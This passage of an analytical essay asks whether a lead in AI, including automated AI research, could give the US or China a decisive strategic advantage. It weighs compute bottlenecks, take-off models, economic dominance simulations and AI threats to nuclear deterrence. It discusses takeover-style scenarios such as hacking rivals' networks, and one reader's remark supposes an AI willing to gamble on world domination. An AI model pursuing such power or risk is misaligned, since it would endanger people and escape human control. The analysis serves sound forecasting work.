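Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek balanced computing against researchers between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a laboratory that can easily swap one for the other buys much more computing per researcher. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which implies that thinking can replace compute. A second estimate was about −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

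The baseline version counts all the research compute a laboratory has. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and laboratories bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if compute and researchers were good substitutes. The second version counts how many experiments a laboratory could run at the size of its largest models. Those models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if experiments and researchers were poor substitutes.

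Neither number is reliable. The study has 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most of them. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments a laboratory could run therefore never changes in their data, so the second version can show little about the effect of changing it. The 90% estimate for OpenAI also suggests that the true ratio was far higher than a third. The baseline depends on how they calculated the price of compute, and another method lowered σ from above 1 to 0.89. Both later joined Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings on this point inconclusive.

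Davidson had already argued against a compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was answering Epoch AI, which had borrowed a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing. In his version of the formula, thinking and compute have equal weight, and the pace of research is:

pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

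If ρ is negative, unlimited thinking on a fixed amount of compute can multiply the pace by at most 2^(1/|ρ|). If σ is 0.7, ρ is about −0.4 and the limit is about six times today's pace.

Davidson thinks that ceiling is implausibly low, because it would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI research only sixfold, even though they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and run them at smaller scale. Manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also get smarter and faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. Better software also lets a laboratory run more experiments of the same quality on the same chips.

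A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Progress in methods did not slow. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the amount of thinking grew a thousandfold or more while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

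He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so the bottleneck would matter little until AI had multiplied research labour by about 100,000. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will make training 100,000 times as effective within a year.

### Why fewer chips mean a smaller speed-up

In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader argued that Davidson and Epoch AI both ignored whether research is already limited by compute or by labour. This objection applies especially to a Chinese laboratory with many good researchers and few chips. The ceiling on how much automation can speed up research depends on the starting point, and such a laboratory starts closer to it.

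Davidson's formula can show how much this matters. Suppose two laboratories have equally large and able human staffs, but one has a tenth of the other's chips. Both obtain an AI that matches their staff. The leader can run enough copies to multiply its research workforce by 100, and the follower, with a tenth of the chips, can multiply its own by only 10. The formula gives these speed-ups:

| Strength of the compute bottleneck | Leader's speed-up | Follower's speed-up |
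|---|---|---|
| None (ρ = 0) | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mild (ρ = −0.2) | 6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Strong (ρ = −0.4) | 3.9-fold | 1.6-fold |

In every row, the leader gains about two and a half to three times as much as the follower, so the laboratory with less compute falls further behind whether bottlenecks are strong or weak. A strong bottleneck reduces the gains for both, and a weak one does not let the follower catch up, because automated researchers also run on chips. Before automation, a laboratory could make up for scarce chips with talented people, whom China has. Automation replaces much of that talent with AI that needs chips to run.

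The new methods may also suit large laboratories better. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found pre-training methods improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In their extreme example, a model's capability is its training compute multiplied by either the quality of the methods or the compute itself, whichever is smaller. If the leader has 10 units of compute, the follower has 1 and the methods have a quality of 1, their capabilities are 10 and 1. If AI researchers then improve the methods tenfold, the leader's capability rises to 100 and the follower's stays at 1.

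The effect is surely milder in reality, and it may partly reflect which methods laboratories chose to look for. Developers who expected more chips every year had good reason to search for methods that work at large scale. A Chinese laboratory could have its automated researchers look for methods that work at small scale instead.

### A worked example

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it automates its research, and automation quadruples its rate of progress. The follower continues at the old pace until it automates its own research six months later. The table measures progress from the point of automation in old-pace months, each equal to the progress either laboratory made in a month before automation.

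| Months since the leader automated | Leader | Follower with a fourfold speed-up | Follower with a twofold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| 18 | 72 | 48 | 24 |

A follower that gets the same fourfold speed-up still reaches each later level of capability six months after the leader. But the leader now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in 24, so the gap in capability has quadrupled.

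If the follower gets only a twofold speed-up, it needs twelve months to cover what the leader did in six. It reaches the leader's month-6 level in month 18, so its calendar lag has doubled to twelve months. The lag keeps growing by one month for every month the leader works.

Automation can also shrink the calendar lag. If the leader sold access to its AI researcher on the first day, a follower with enough chips could speed up fourfold at once. It would still be behind by six months of work at the old pace, but it could do that work in a month and a half at the new pace. If the leader waited three months to sell access, the lag would be just under four months. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already use American models to speed up their own research, so the delay between internal use and public release would matter far more than it does today.

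The example also assumes that the fourfold speed-up lasts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of the work than others, which could produce short growth spurts. For example, if code already runs at half a chip's top speed, improving the code can at most double its speed. A leader whose spurt ended at such a limit would have to wait for slower kinds of progress, and the follower could catch up.

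### How automated is AI research in late 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of their own progress, and Cunningham and colleagues collect most of them. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes at least 80% of that code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.

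OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, and the company has not said what it is now. The increase shows that OpenAI considers automated researchers worth a fast-growing part of its scarce chips.

Both companies benefit from looking advanced, and staff are poor judges of their own productivity. In a broader survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Anthropic has also found that human code review has become the bottleneck. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising but people still choose the direction, and that its models do not yet improve themselves without help.

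Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would speed up even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Three quantities have to multiply to more than 1:

- how much methods improve for a given growth in research effort
- how much a more capable model adds to research effort
- how much better methods add to a model's capability

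They estimated the first at about 1, because methods and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, they put the third at about 6.5. The second therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

The best available evidence falls well short of that threshold. Claude's score rose 16 points from February 2025, when coding agents began to spread, to the release of Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9%. The METR survey would imply only 2% to 4% per point. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over the same period to reach the threshold.

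The threshold is uncertain, however. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that methods as a whole, including post-training, improve tenfold a year. Using that estimate in their formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. They treat the result as a rough calculation, find that the feedback is getting stronger, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

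Automated AI research might also improve some abilities more than others. AI can quickly practise skills whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code and proving theorems. Cunningham and colleagues think faster progress in such narrow skills is more likely in the near term than faster progress across the board. A lead in only these skills could still be dangerous in hacking, where success is also easy to check, but it would probably fall short of decisive AI.

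Forecasts of full automation differ by years. Kokotajlo (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) expects AI companies to reach the point in mid-2028 where they would rather lose all their human programmers than their AI ones, and his colleague Eli Lifland expects this in mid-2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May that a system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave only a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (chips combined with better methods) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) gave 8%.

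### What a Chinese laboratory would need

If AI research is automated between 2028 and 2030, China's chip shortage will probably be at least as severe then as it is now. The loop would favour a Chinese laboratory only if something outweighed that shortage.

Better software could do so in principle. If *r* is above 1, a laboratory with better software makes faster progress on the same chips, so a large enough head start could cancel a shortage. In the simplest model, in which research needs only AI researchers and no experiments, a laboratory with *R* times fewer chips matches the leader's pace when its software is better by this factor:

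software advantage needed = *R*^(*r* ÷ (*r* − 1))

With a tenfold shortage of computing power, an *r* of 3.6 requires software about 24 times as good as the leader's. An *r* of 2 requires software 100 times as good, and the middle estimate of 1.2 requires a million times. At 1 or below, no software advantage is enough. The required advantage is so large when *r* is only slightly above 1 because better software adds AI researchers but also uses up the easy discoveries, and the two effects nearly cancel. At the usual improvement of 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold advantage is about five years of progress.

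A Chinese laboratory that automated its research a few months before the Americans would therefore be unlikely to stay ahead. The American laboratories would overtake it soon after automating their own research, unless it had already used its lead to stop them. If the Chinese laboratory obtained an American AI system that could do the research, it would no longer have to start later, but it would still be short of computing power and could run only a tenth as many copies as the Americans.

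Money is unlikely to fix the shortage either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips. An American company can complete that loop within the limits of TSMC's production. The loop is weaker for a Chinese company because the same revenue buys far less compute.

China's best prospect is that people remain the bottleneck in AI research. If humans had to do a quarter of the work, even infinitely fast AI could speed up research by only four times, however many chips it ran on. American laboratories would reach that limit first, but Chinese laboratories could also reach it with fewer chips, and their staff are good enough to do the human part. They would then get nearly the same speed-up as the American laboratories, as in the middle column of the worked example. Their lag in calendar time would stay about where it is now,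 though each month of it would represent four months of research at today's pace.

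## How long must a lead last to become decisive?

A lead in AI is decisive only if it lasts long enough for the leader to turn it into power that its rival cannot undo. The time this takes is the conversion time, and it must be shorter than the calendar lead, which is how long the rival takes to reach the leader's present level.

The capability gap, meaning how much better the leader's AI is at a given moment, can grow while the calendar lead stays the same. If automated research quadruples the pace of progress, for example, a leader six months ahead has a far better AI than its rival, but still only six months to use it before the rival matches it.

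Better AI also shortens conversion, though mainly the part that consists of thinking:

conversion time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + building time

If a new weapon takes two years to design and three to test and produce, AI that designs ten times as fast cuts the total from five years to 3.2, and even instant design would leave three years. Robots might speed up production too, but they would have to be built first.

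### What a leader could do in 3, 6, 12 or 24 months

Hacking is probably the fastest way to make a lead decisive. Anthropic claims that a government can field a new AI capability for finding software flaws, choosing targets or coordinating drone swarms "in weeks, not years". It gives no evidence for that timescale, but it reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. An attacker could presumably use such a model to find flaws just as quickly.

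A leader that had only broken into a rival's networks would lose much of its advantage once the rival got a similar model and could find and close the same security holes. To gain a lasting advantage, the leader would have to either do damage the rival could not repair or keep hidden access while the rival cleaned up its networks. Nobody knows how long either would take.

A software update can quickly reach drones already in service, but a new weapon needs testing, mass production and trained crews. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce the first atomic bombs, even with funding from a superpower at war. Expanding industry can take even longer. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, cites construction times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre and 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory.

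| Use of the lead | Conversion time | Basis | Leads long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a rival's networks | weeks | Anthropic's claim | 3, 6, 12 and 24 months |
| New software for weapons already in service | 1 to 6 months | guess, starting from Anthropic's "weeks" | 12 and 24 months, perhaps 3 or 6 |
| Lasting control of a rival's networks | 6 to 12 months or more | guess | 24 months, perhaps 12 |
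| A new type of weapon in large numbers | 3 to 5 years | guess | none |
| A new data centre | 15 to 66 months | Sytsma | 24 months, if construction is fast |
| A new chip factory | 30 to 78 months | Sytsma | none |

Most of the quickest uses give the leader power that a rival can later undo. The leader might gain lasting control of a rival's networks, or build a data centre unusually fast, within 24 months, but chip factories and large numbers of new weapons would take longer. A short lead could still become decisive if the leader spent its first months holding its rival back. A country six months ahead that set its rival back by two years would have a 30-month lead, provided the rival could not deter the attack or recover sooner.

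### Bostrom: a fast take-off

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the pace at which an AI improves as a fraction:

speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI begins to supply most of the effort. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. He also expects recalcitrance to fall. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, he concludes that a fast or medium take-off is likely but does not rule out a slow one. The guide's writer doubts the argument.

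Bostrom calls a take-off fast if it lasts days at most, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or longer. If the take-off lasts a week, a leader six months ahead finishes before its rival starts and has almost half a year in which only its own AI is far beyond human ability. If the take-off lasts three years, a rival six months behind is already five-sixths of the way through when the leader finishes. Bostrom still thinks that exponential growth after the crossover raises the chance of a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", as quoted in a reading blog's chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020).

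Katja Grace points out that most of a leading project's improvement comes from the rest of the world until the crossover, when its own AI starts to contribute more. Until then, the rest of the world must be improving at a similar pace, so the leader pulls away only after the crossover. Christiano expects technologies to spread, but he accepts that very fast change would give somebody a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. For example, if AI research suddenly became by far the most valuable activity, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them. Without such a jump, he sees little reason to treat AI as an exception.

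*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines going to sleep with China six months ahead and waking up to find that it has fusion, nanotechnology and starships. Its writer doubts this would happen while compute limits AI progress. A starship must also be built after it is designed. If Bostrom's argument is right, the leader would have a very large advantage in capability, but that advantage would become decisive within months only if the AI could win without much construction, for instance through hacking, or could speed up construction enormously.

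### Kokotajlo: a slow take-off

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow take-off. He restated the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* but withdrew one of its main steps.

He started from Christiano's expectation that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo thinks that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could plausibly have conquered the world. If faster progress shortens the lead needed in proportion, then:

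lead needed = 30 years ÷ speed-up

If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a country would need a three-year lead to gain a decisive advantage, and at a hundred times as fast it would need less than four months. Leads of this size are fairly common in technology today. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could keep its lead by hoarding its innovations, since it could use its own secrets as well as everything its rivals published.

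Kokotajlo withdrew the step in his argument that said the lead would last. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year. They need a year to catch up. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, they need about five weeks, and the leader must have 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. Kokotajlo compares the two projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If a strong wind behind both cars provides most of the acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind represents published research, which in his example gives the leader 90% of its new ideas.

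Kokotajlo's two points largely cancel out. Faster progress shortens both the lead a country needs and the lead a given stock of secrets provides, by the same factor. However fast progress is, the leader must hold as many secret ideas as the world would have discovered in 30 years at the old pace. A reader suggested measuring leads in ideas instead of years, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. He now believes that a slow take-off makes a decisive advantage less likely the more widely research is spread. But he thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably have enough to gain one.

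Christiano objected that hoarding may not work because a company that refuses to sell its technology earns less than competitors that sell, and so has less to spend on chips and research. In a fast-growing economy, investors rich enough to support it one year would be too poor to do so a few years later. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the whole economy and give the money to a secret project. Christiano agrees that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. His objection therefore applies much less to the United States or China than to a company.

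Leaks can also shrink a lead. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology to itself and failed. Kokotajlo answers that spies had decades and a whole economy to steal from, whereas an AI company would need to keep its secrets for only a few years or months. He also expects AI research to speed up more than spying does, though he is unsure whether the difference is large enough to keep a lead from shrinking. A leader would also have to stop rivals from training on its models' outputs, which means selling less access and earning less money.

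The 30-year figure is shaky because it rests on imagined wars between countries of different periods. Kokotajlo thought that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. A reader replied that its tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. Smaller technological leads have sometimes been enough. A few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, but they also had local allies and carried diseases to which the local people had no immunity. Whether a lead is decisive depends on what the leader can obtain, who helps it and what it wants to control.

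### Sytsma's model of economic dominance

Sytsma studies whether the economic gap between two blocs closes or widens on its own. He says the leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback keeps widening the gap until the follower can no longer restore the balance. His model tracks how good each bloc's AI is, how much work that AI does in the economy, and how much hardware the bloc has to run it. Some versions add ordinary capital, such as factories and machines. Together these determine the gap in income per person.

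Several feedbacks can widen the gaps:

- Better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI.
- Better AI is easier to put to work, and experience from using it improves it further.
- Higher income pays for more hardware, which lets more AI work.

Other forces close them. The follower copies technology, markets fill up, and a shortage of hardware stops the leader from using as much AI as it wants. Each gap would therefore shrink by some fraction a year if nothing fed it. When hardware is plentiful and better AI does not speed up its own research, the gaps widen only if:

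learning from use × use from better AI > shrinkage of the quality gap × shrinkage of the use gap

For example, if both gaps shrink by 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. The leader's advantage fades if the two feedbacks are 0.1 each, because their product of 0.01 is below 0.04, and grows if they are 0.3 each, because their product is 0.09. The condition does not depend on the length of the lead.

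Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the strength of each feedback at random from a wide range. The leader gets a head start in technology, use and hardware, meaning that an outside advantage makes it grow faster for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. These months measure how long the advantage lasts, not the leader's calendar lead. At the middle of his range, a six-month head start puts the leader about 1.3 times ahead in each respect, and the largest value over 24 months puts it about seven times ahead.

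The table gives the results after 20 years. In each cell, the first figure is for economies where investment responds quickly and the second for those where it responds slowly.

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays under 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
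| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

In Sytsma's model, a longer head start makes the gap larger but hardly changes whether it closes. He keeps the strength of the feedbacks the same however far ahead the leader is, so a lead of any size grows if the feedbacks are strong enough and fades if they are too weak. The model therefore gives no minimum length for a decisive lead.

In the middle column's runs, the leader was on average only 30% richer than the follower after 20 years, which few people would call dominance. A hundredfold gap would be much closer to dominance, but to open one in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

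About half of all the runs, 2,024, reached the hundredfold gap. In 1,942 of them, better AI sped up its own research. Another 80 got there by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two by learning from use alone, because hardware usually ran short as use expanded. Runs with self-accelerating research took about ten years on average. Sytsma adds in a short online summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that some of these took only three years, while runs that reached the gap in other ways took about 14.5.

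The share of runs ending in dominance depends on the ranges Sytsma chose. He let the self-reinforcement of AI research vary from −0.3 to 0.5, where a positive value means that a lead in technology reinforces itself. If every value is equally likely, about 62% of runs, or 2,500, have a positive one. Roughly 78% of those reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks self-reinforcing research has only a 20% chance would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about a fifth of the time.

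The top of that range is also uncertain. Sytsma derived it from the Forethought report by Eth and Davidson, using a middle case in which automation makes software progress four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a lead over the follower. If less of it survives, the gap widens more slowly.

### Can the follower stop it?

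Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could adopt once the leader is five times as rich. What he calls full-stack denial restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and ability to expand, while ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have opened within 20 years.

| Policy | Research accelerates itself | Research does not |
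|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | under 1% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | under 1% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | under 1% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap under self-accelerating research, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Strong denial applied much earlier prevented the gap in about a quarter of cases. Acting early generally did more than acting forcefully, because the feedbacks had a smaller lead to amplify.

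Denial closely resembles the export controls the United States already imposes on China. If China somehow got ahead, Washington could keep those controls in place without waiting for a fivefold gap. Denial would be far harder for China as the follower, because it controls much less of the supply of advanced chips.

Sytsma suggests in his summary that China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale could give it an economic advantage without the best AI models. In his model, that is possible only in the minority of runs where reinvestment drives the gap. American companies also have far more AI hardware now.

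Several assumptions limit the model's predictions. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in any task, and he calculates in an appendix that gaps in the use of AI matter less while human work remains important. He also keeps every feedback constant for 20 years. If a follower caught up faster the further behind it was, which is plausible because it would have more to copy, the gap would eventually stop widening, though it would still be large. The model has only two blocs, with no allies and almost no trade, and the AI always does what its owners intend. Most importantly, the model measures income, and Sytsma does not claim that a richer bloc could force its will on a poorer one.

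### The American nuclear monopoly

Situational Awareness compares the military advantage from superintelligence only with that from nuclear weapons, so the American monopoly on the atomic bomb is a natural test. The monopoly lasted a little over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, and did not give the United States dominance over the Soviet Union.

Turning the US nuclear monopoly into domination would have been slow. In the first year the United States had only a few bombs, and it had no long-range missiles, so its bombers would have had to get past strong Soviet air defences. One reader of KatjaGrace's guide expected an attack to provoke the Soviet army into overrunning the rest of Europe. But the United States never tried to use its monopoly this way, so we cannot tell from this case whether four years would have been enough. Another reader argued that a government would refuse a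 gamble with equal odds of world domination and its own destruction, whereas an AI that cared only about the size of the prize might accept it.

The US nuclear monopoly shows that a country can be the only one with the world's most powerful weapon for four years without becoming dominant. The comparison may even overstate the advantage of a lead in AI. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* calls nuclear weapons a binary technology, because a country either has them or does not. The Soviet Union had none until 1949, whereas a country seven months behind in AI has a slightly older version of the leader's technology. That difference would disappear if an AI take-off were fast enough to leave the follower with nothing comparable.

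Faster progress could also make a shorter monopoly more powerful. By Kokotajlo's scaling rule, if technology advanced ten times as fast as in the 1940s, a lead of about five months would be equivalent to four years of nuclear monopoly then, and a 12-month lead to a decade. The rule would work only if factories, aircraft and armies sped up as much as research did. Otherwise, a leader might design ten years' worth of new weapons in a year but have time to build few of them.

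### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening the chip controls and stopping distillation. In its favourable scenario, China does not match the new American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

Anthropic wants the lead so that democracies have time to agree on rules for AI, secure their own networks, deter aggression and bargain with Beijing from strength. None of this requires making it impossible for a rival to catch up, so the claim is weaker than Bostrom's. By the estimates in the table of conversion times, 12 months would be enough to repair a lot of software and improve existing weapons, but not to build the industry for lasting dominance. Anthropic calls a lead of this size "enormously advantageous", but it does not explain why 12 months would be enough or 6 too short.

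The company also hopes the lead will keep growing, which matters as much as its length. A one-off lead of 12 months ends when China catches up, but with a standing lead of 12 months, the United States already has the next generation of models whenever China matches the current one. The leader can then keep building factories for years without losing its place. But a standing lead does not by itself make the follower helpless, since an older generation of AI may still be good enough to defend a country.

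### The lengths each view implies

| View | Lead needed | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, fast take-off | weeks to a few months | the take-off lasts days, and the AI can win without much construction |
| Kokotajlo, original argument | 4 months to 3 years | progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and the lead does not shrink as progress speeds up |
| Sytsma, strong feedbacks | any lead, but often ten years or more to reach a hundredfold gap | the feedbacks stay strong for that long |
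| Sytsma, weak feedbacks | no length is enough | the gaps keep closing |
| Nuclear monopoly | probably more than four years, or a leader willing to attack | AI resembles the atomic bomb, and conversion does not speed up |
| Anthropic | 12 to 24 months | the aim is influence and security |

American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones by public release, or about nine if unreleased models are counted. That is long enough for the quickest ways to turn a lead in AI into a strategic advantage, such as breaking into networks, but not for the slower ones. For the lead to become decisive, there would have to be a very fast take-off, a successful attempt to slow China down, or years of staying ahead.

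A Chinese lead won through a better method would probably last only months, until American laboratories copied the method, so China would need to turn the lead into a decisive advantage within that time. If doing so takes years, being first would not be enough for either country, and the one with more compute would have the better chance of staying ahead for that long.

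## Could nuclear deterrence or sabotage keep a lead from becoming decisive?

A country far ahead in AI could have better weapons and a much larger economy and still be unable to protect its cities from a rival's nuclear missiles. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would have to remove that threat. A rival that expected this might attack the leader's AI project first.

### Why a nuclear-armed rival is hard to dominate

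Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker, known as a second-strike capability. The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive. The United States spreads its weapons among silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think deterrence will probably survive AI. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, they said that the side willing to run greater risks tends to win a dispute between nuclear powers, and that side may not be the stronger one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little influence over what Russia cares about most.

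The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and about 15 times its population. The gap in output per person is therefore about 70-fold, not far below the hundredfold gap in Sytsma's simulations. North Korea's government has survived and kept its nuclear weapons. Chinese support has also helped it, so deterrence may not be the only reason.

Deterrence protects only what a country would risk nuclear war for, such as its territory and system of government. A country that came second in AI could still lose export markets, allies and influence.

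### What AI would have to do

An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between its leaders and their weapons, or shoot down the missiles it fired in reply.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But the submarines' owner could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous.

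AI is better suited to finding truck-mounted missiles. Spy agencies already collect more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can review, and China displays its launchers in parades, which provides pictures for training AI to recognize them. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be with nuclear warheads, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed. But the defender can hang nets over roads, build decoys or drive its trucks faster, and none of this requires advanced AI.

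Missile defence has to track hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit them in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A rival could also bypass the defences, for example with a nuclear-powered torpedo like Russia's or a bomb smuggled in beforehand.

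He thinks hacking is the most likely way for AI to disrupt a rival's command of its weapons. But an attacker cannot test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war. Some retaliation also doesn't require a working command system. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if Britain is destroyed, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system meant to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

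Small chances of failure add up when there are many targets. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

Nuclear strategists disagree about whether an attacker must destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons to gain an advantage. Most academics think that destroying 90% of China's weapons would be of little use, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that the ability to limit damage makes their threats more credible. If the US government still believes this, AI could strengthen its bargaining position well before the United States could use AI to disarm China.

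### How long it would take to build

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the best case that deterrence could fail. He argues that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive. Building $10 million interceptors to stop $1 million missiles makes little economic sense. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival still paid $1 million per missile, building more interceptors would make sense. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

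Pimpale's example needs more than a tenfold cut, which would only bring the interceptor's cost down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, the other costs, including materials, factory work and launches, would also have to fall by about 70% to 80%. He expects parts to get cheaper, because much of their price pays for design and testing, and he thinks defence companies have more to save than commercial ones.

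To find and track submarines, he proposes radar satellites that detect their wakes, laser satellites that can detect them up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow the submarines the satellites find. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down surviving missiles. He also thinks greater accuracy would let attackers use much smaller warheads, which would cut a strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to order one.

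The table gives rough times for each task. The times for the first two are guesses.

| Task | What the leader needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt command networks | malware and hidden access | 6 to 12 months or more |
| Find truck-mounted missiles | better analysis of existing data, then more satellites | months for the analysis, years for the satellites |
| Find every submarine | satellites, sensors and underwater drones | mid-2030s or later (Pimpale); more than 20 years (Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy cites) |
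| Stop surviving missiles | tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | mid-2030s or later (Pimpale); about 20 years for the smaller system Washington is considering |

A disarming strike needs nearly all of these at once, so its timing depends on the slowest task. The leader would probably have to stay ahead for about a decade.

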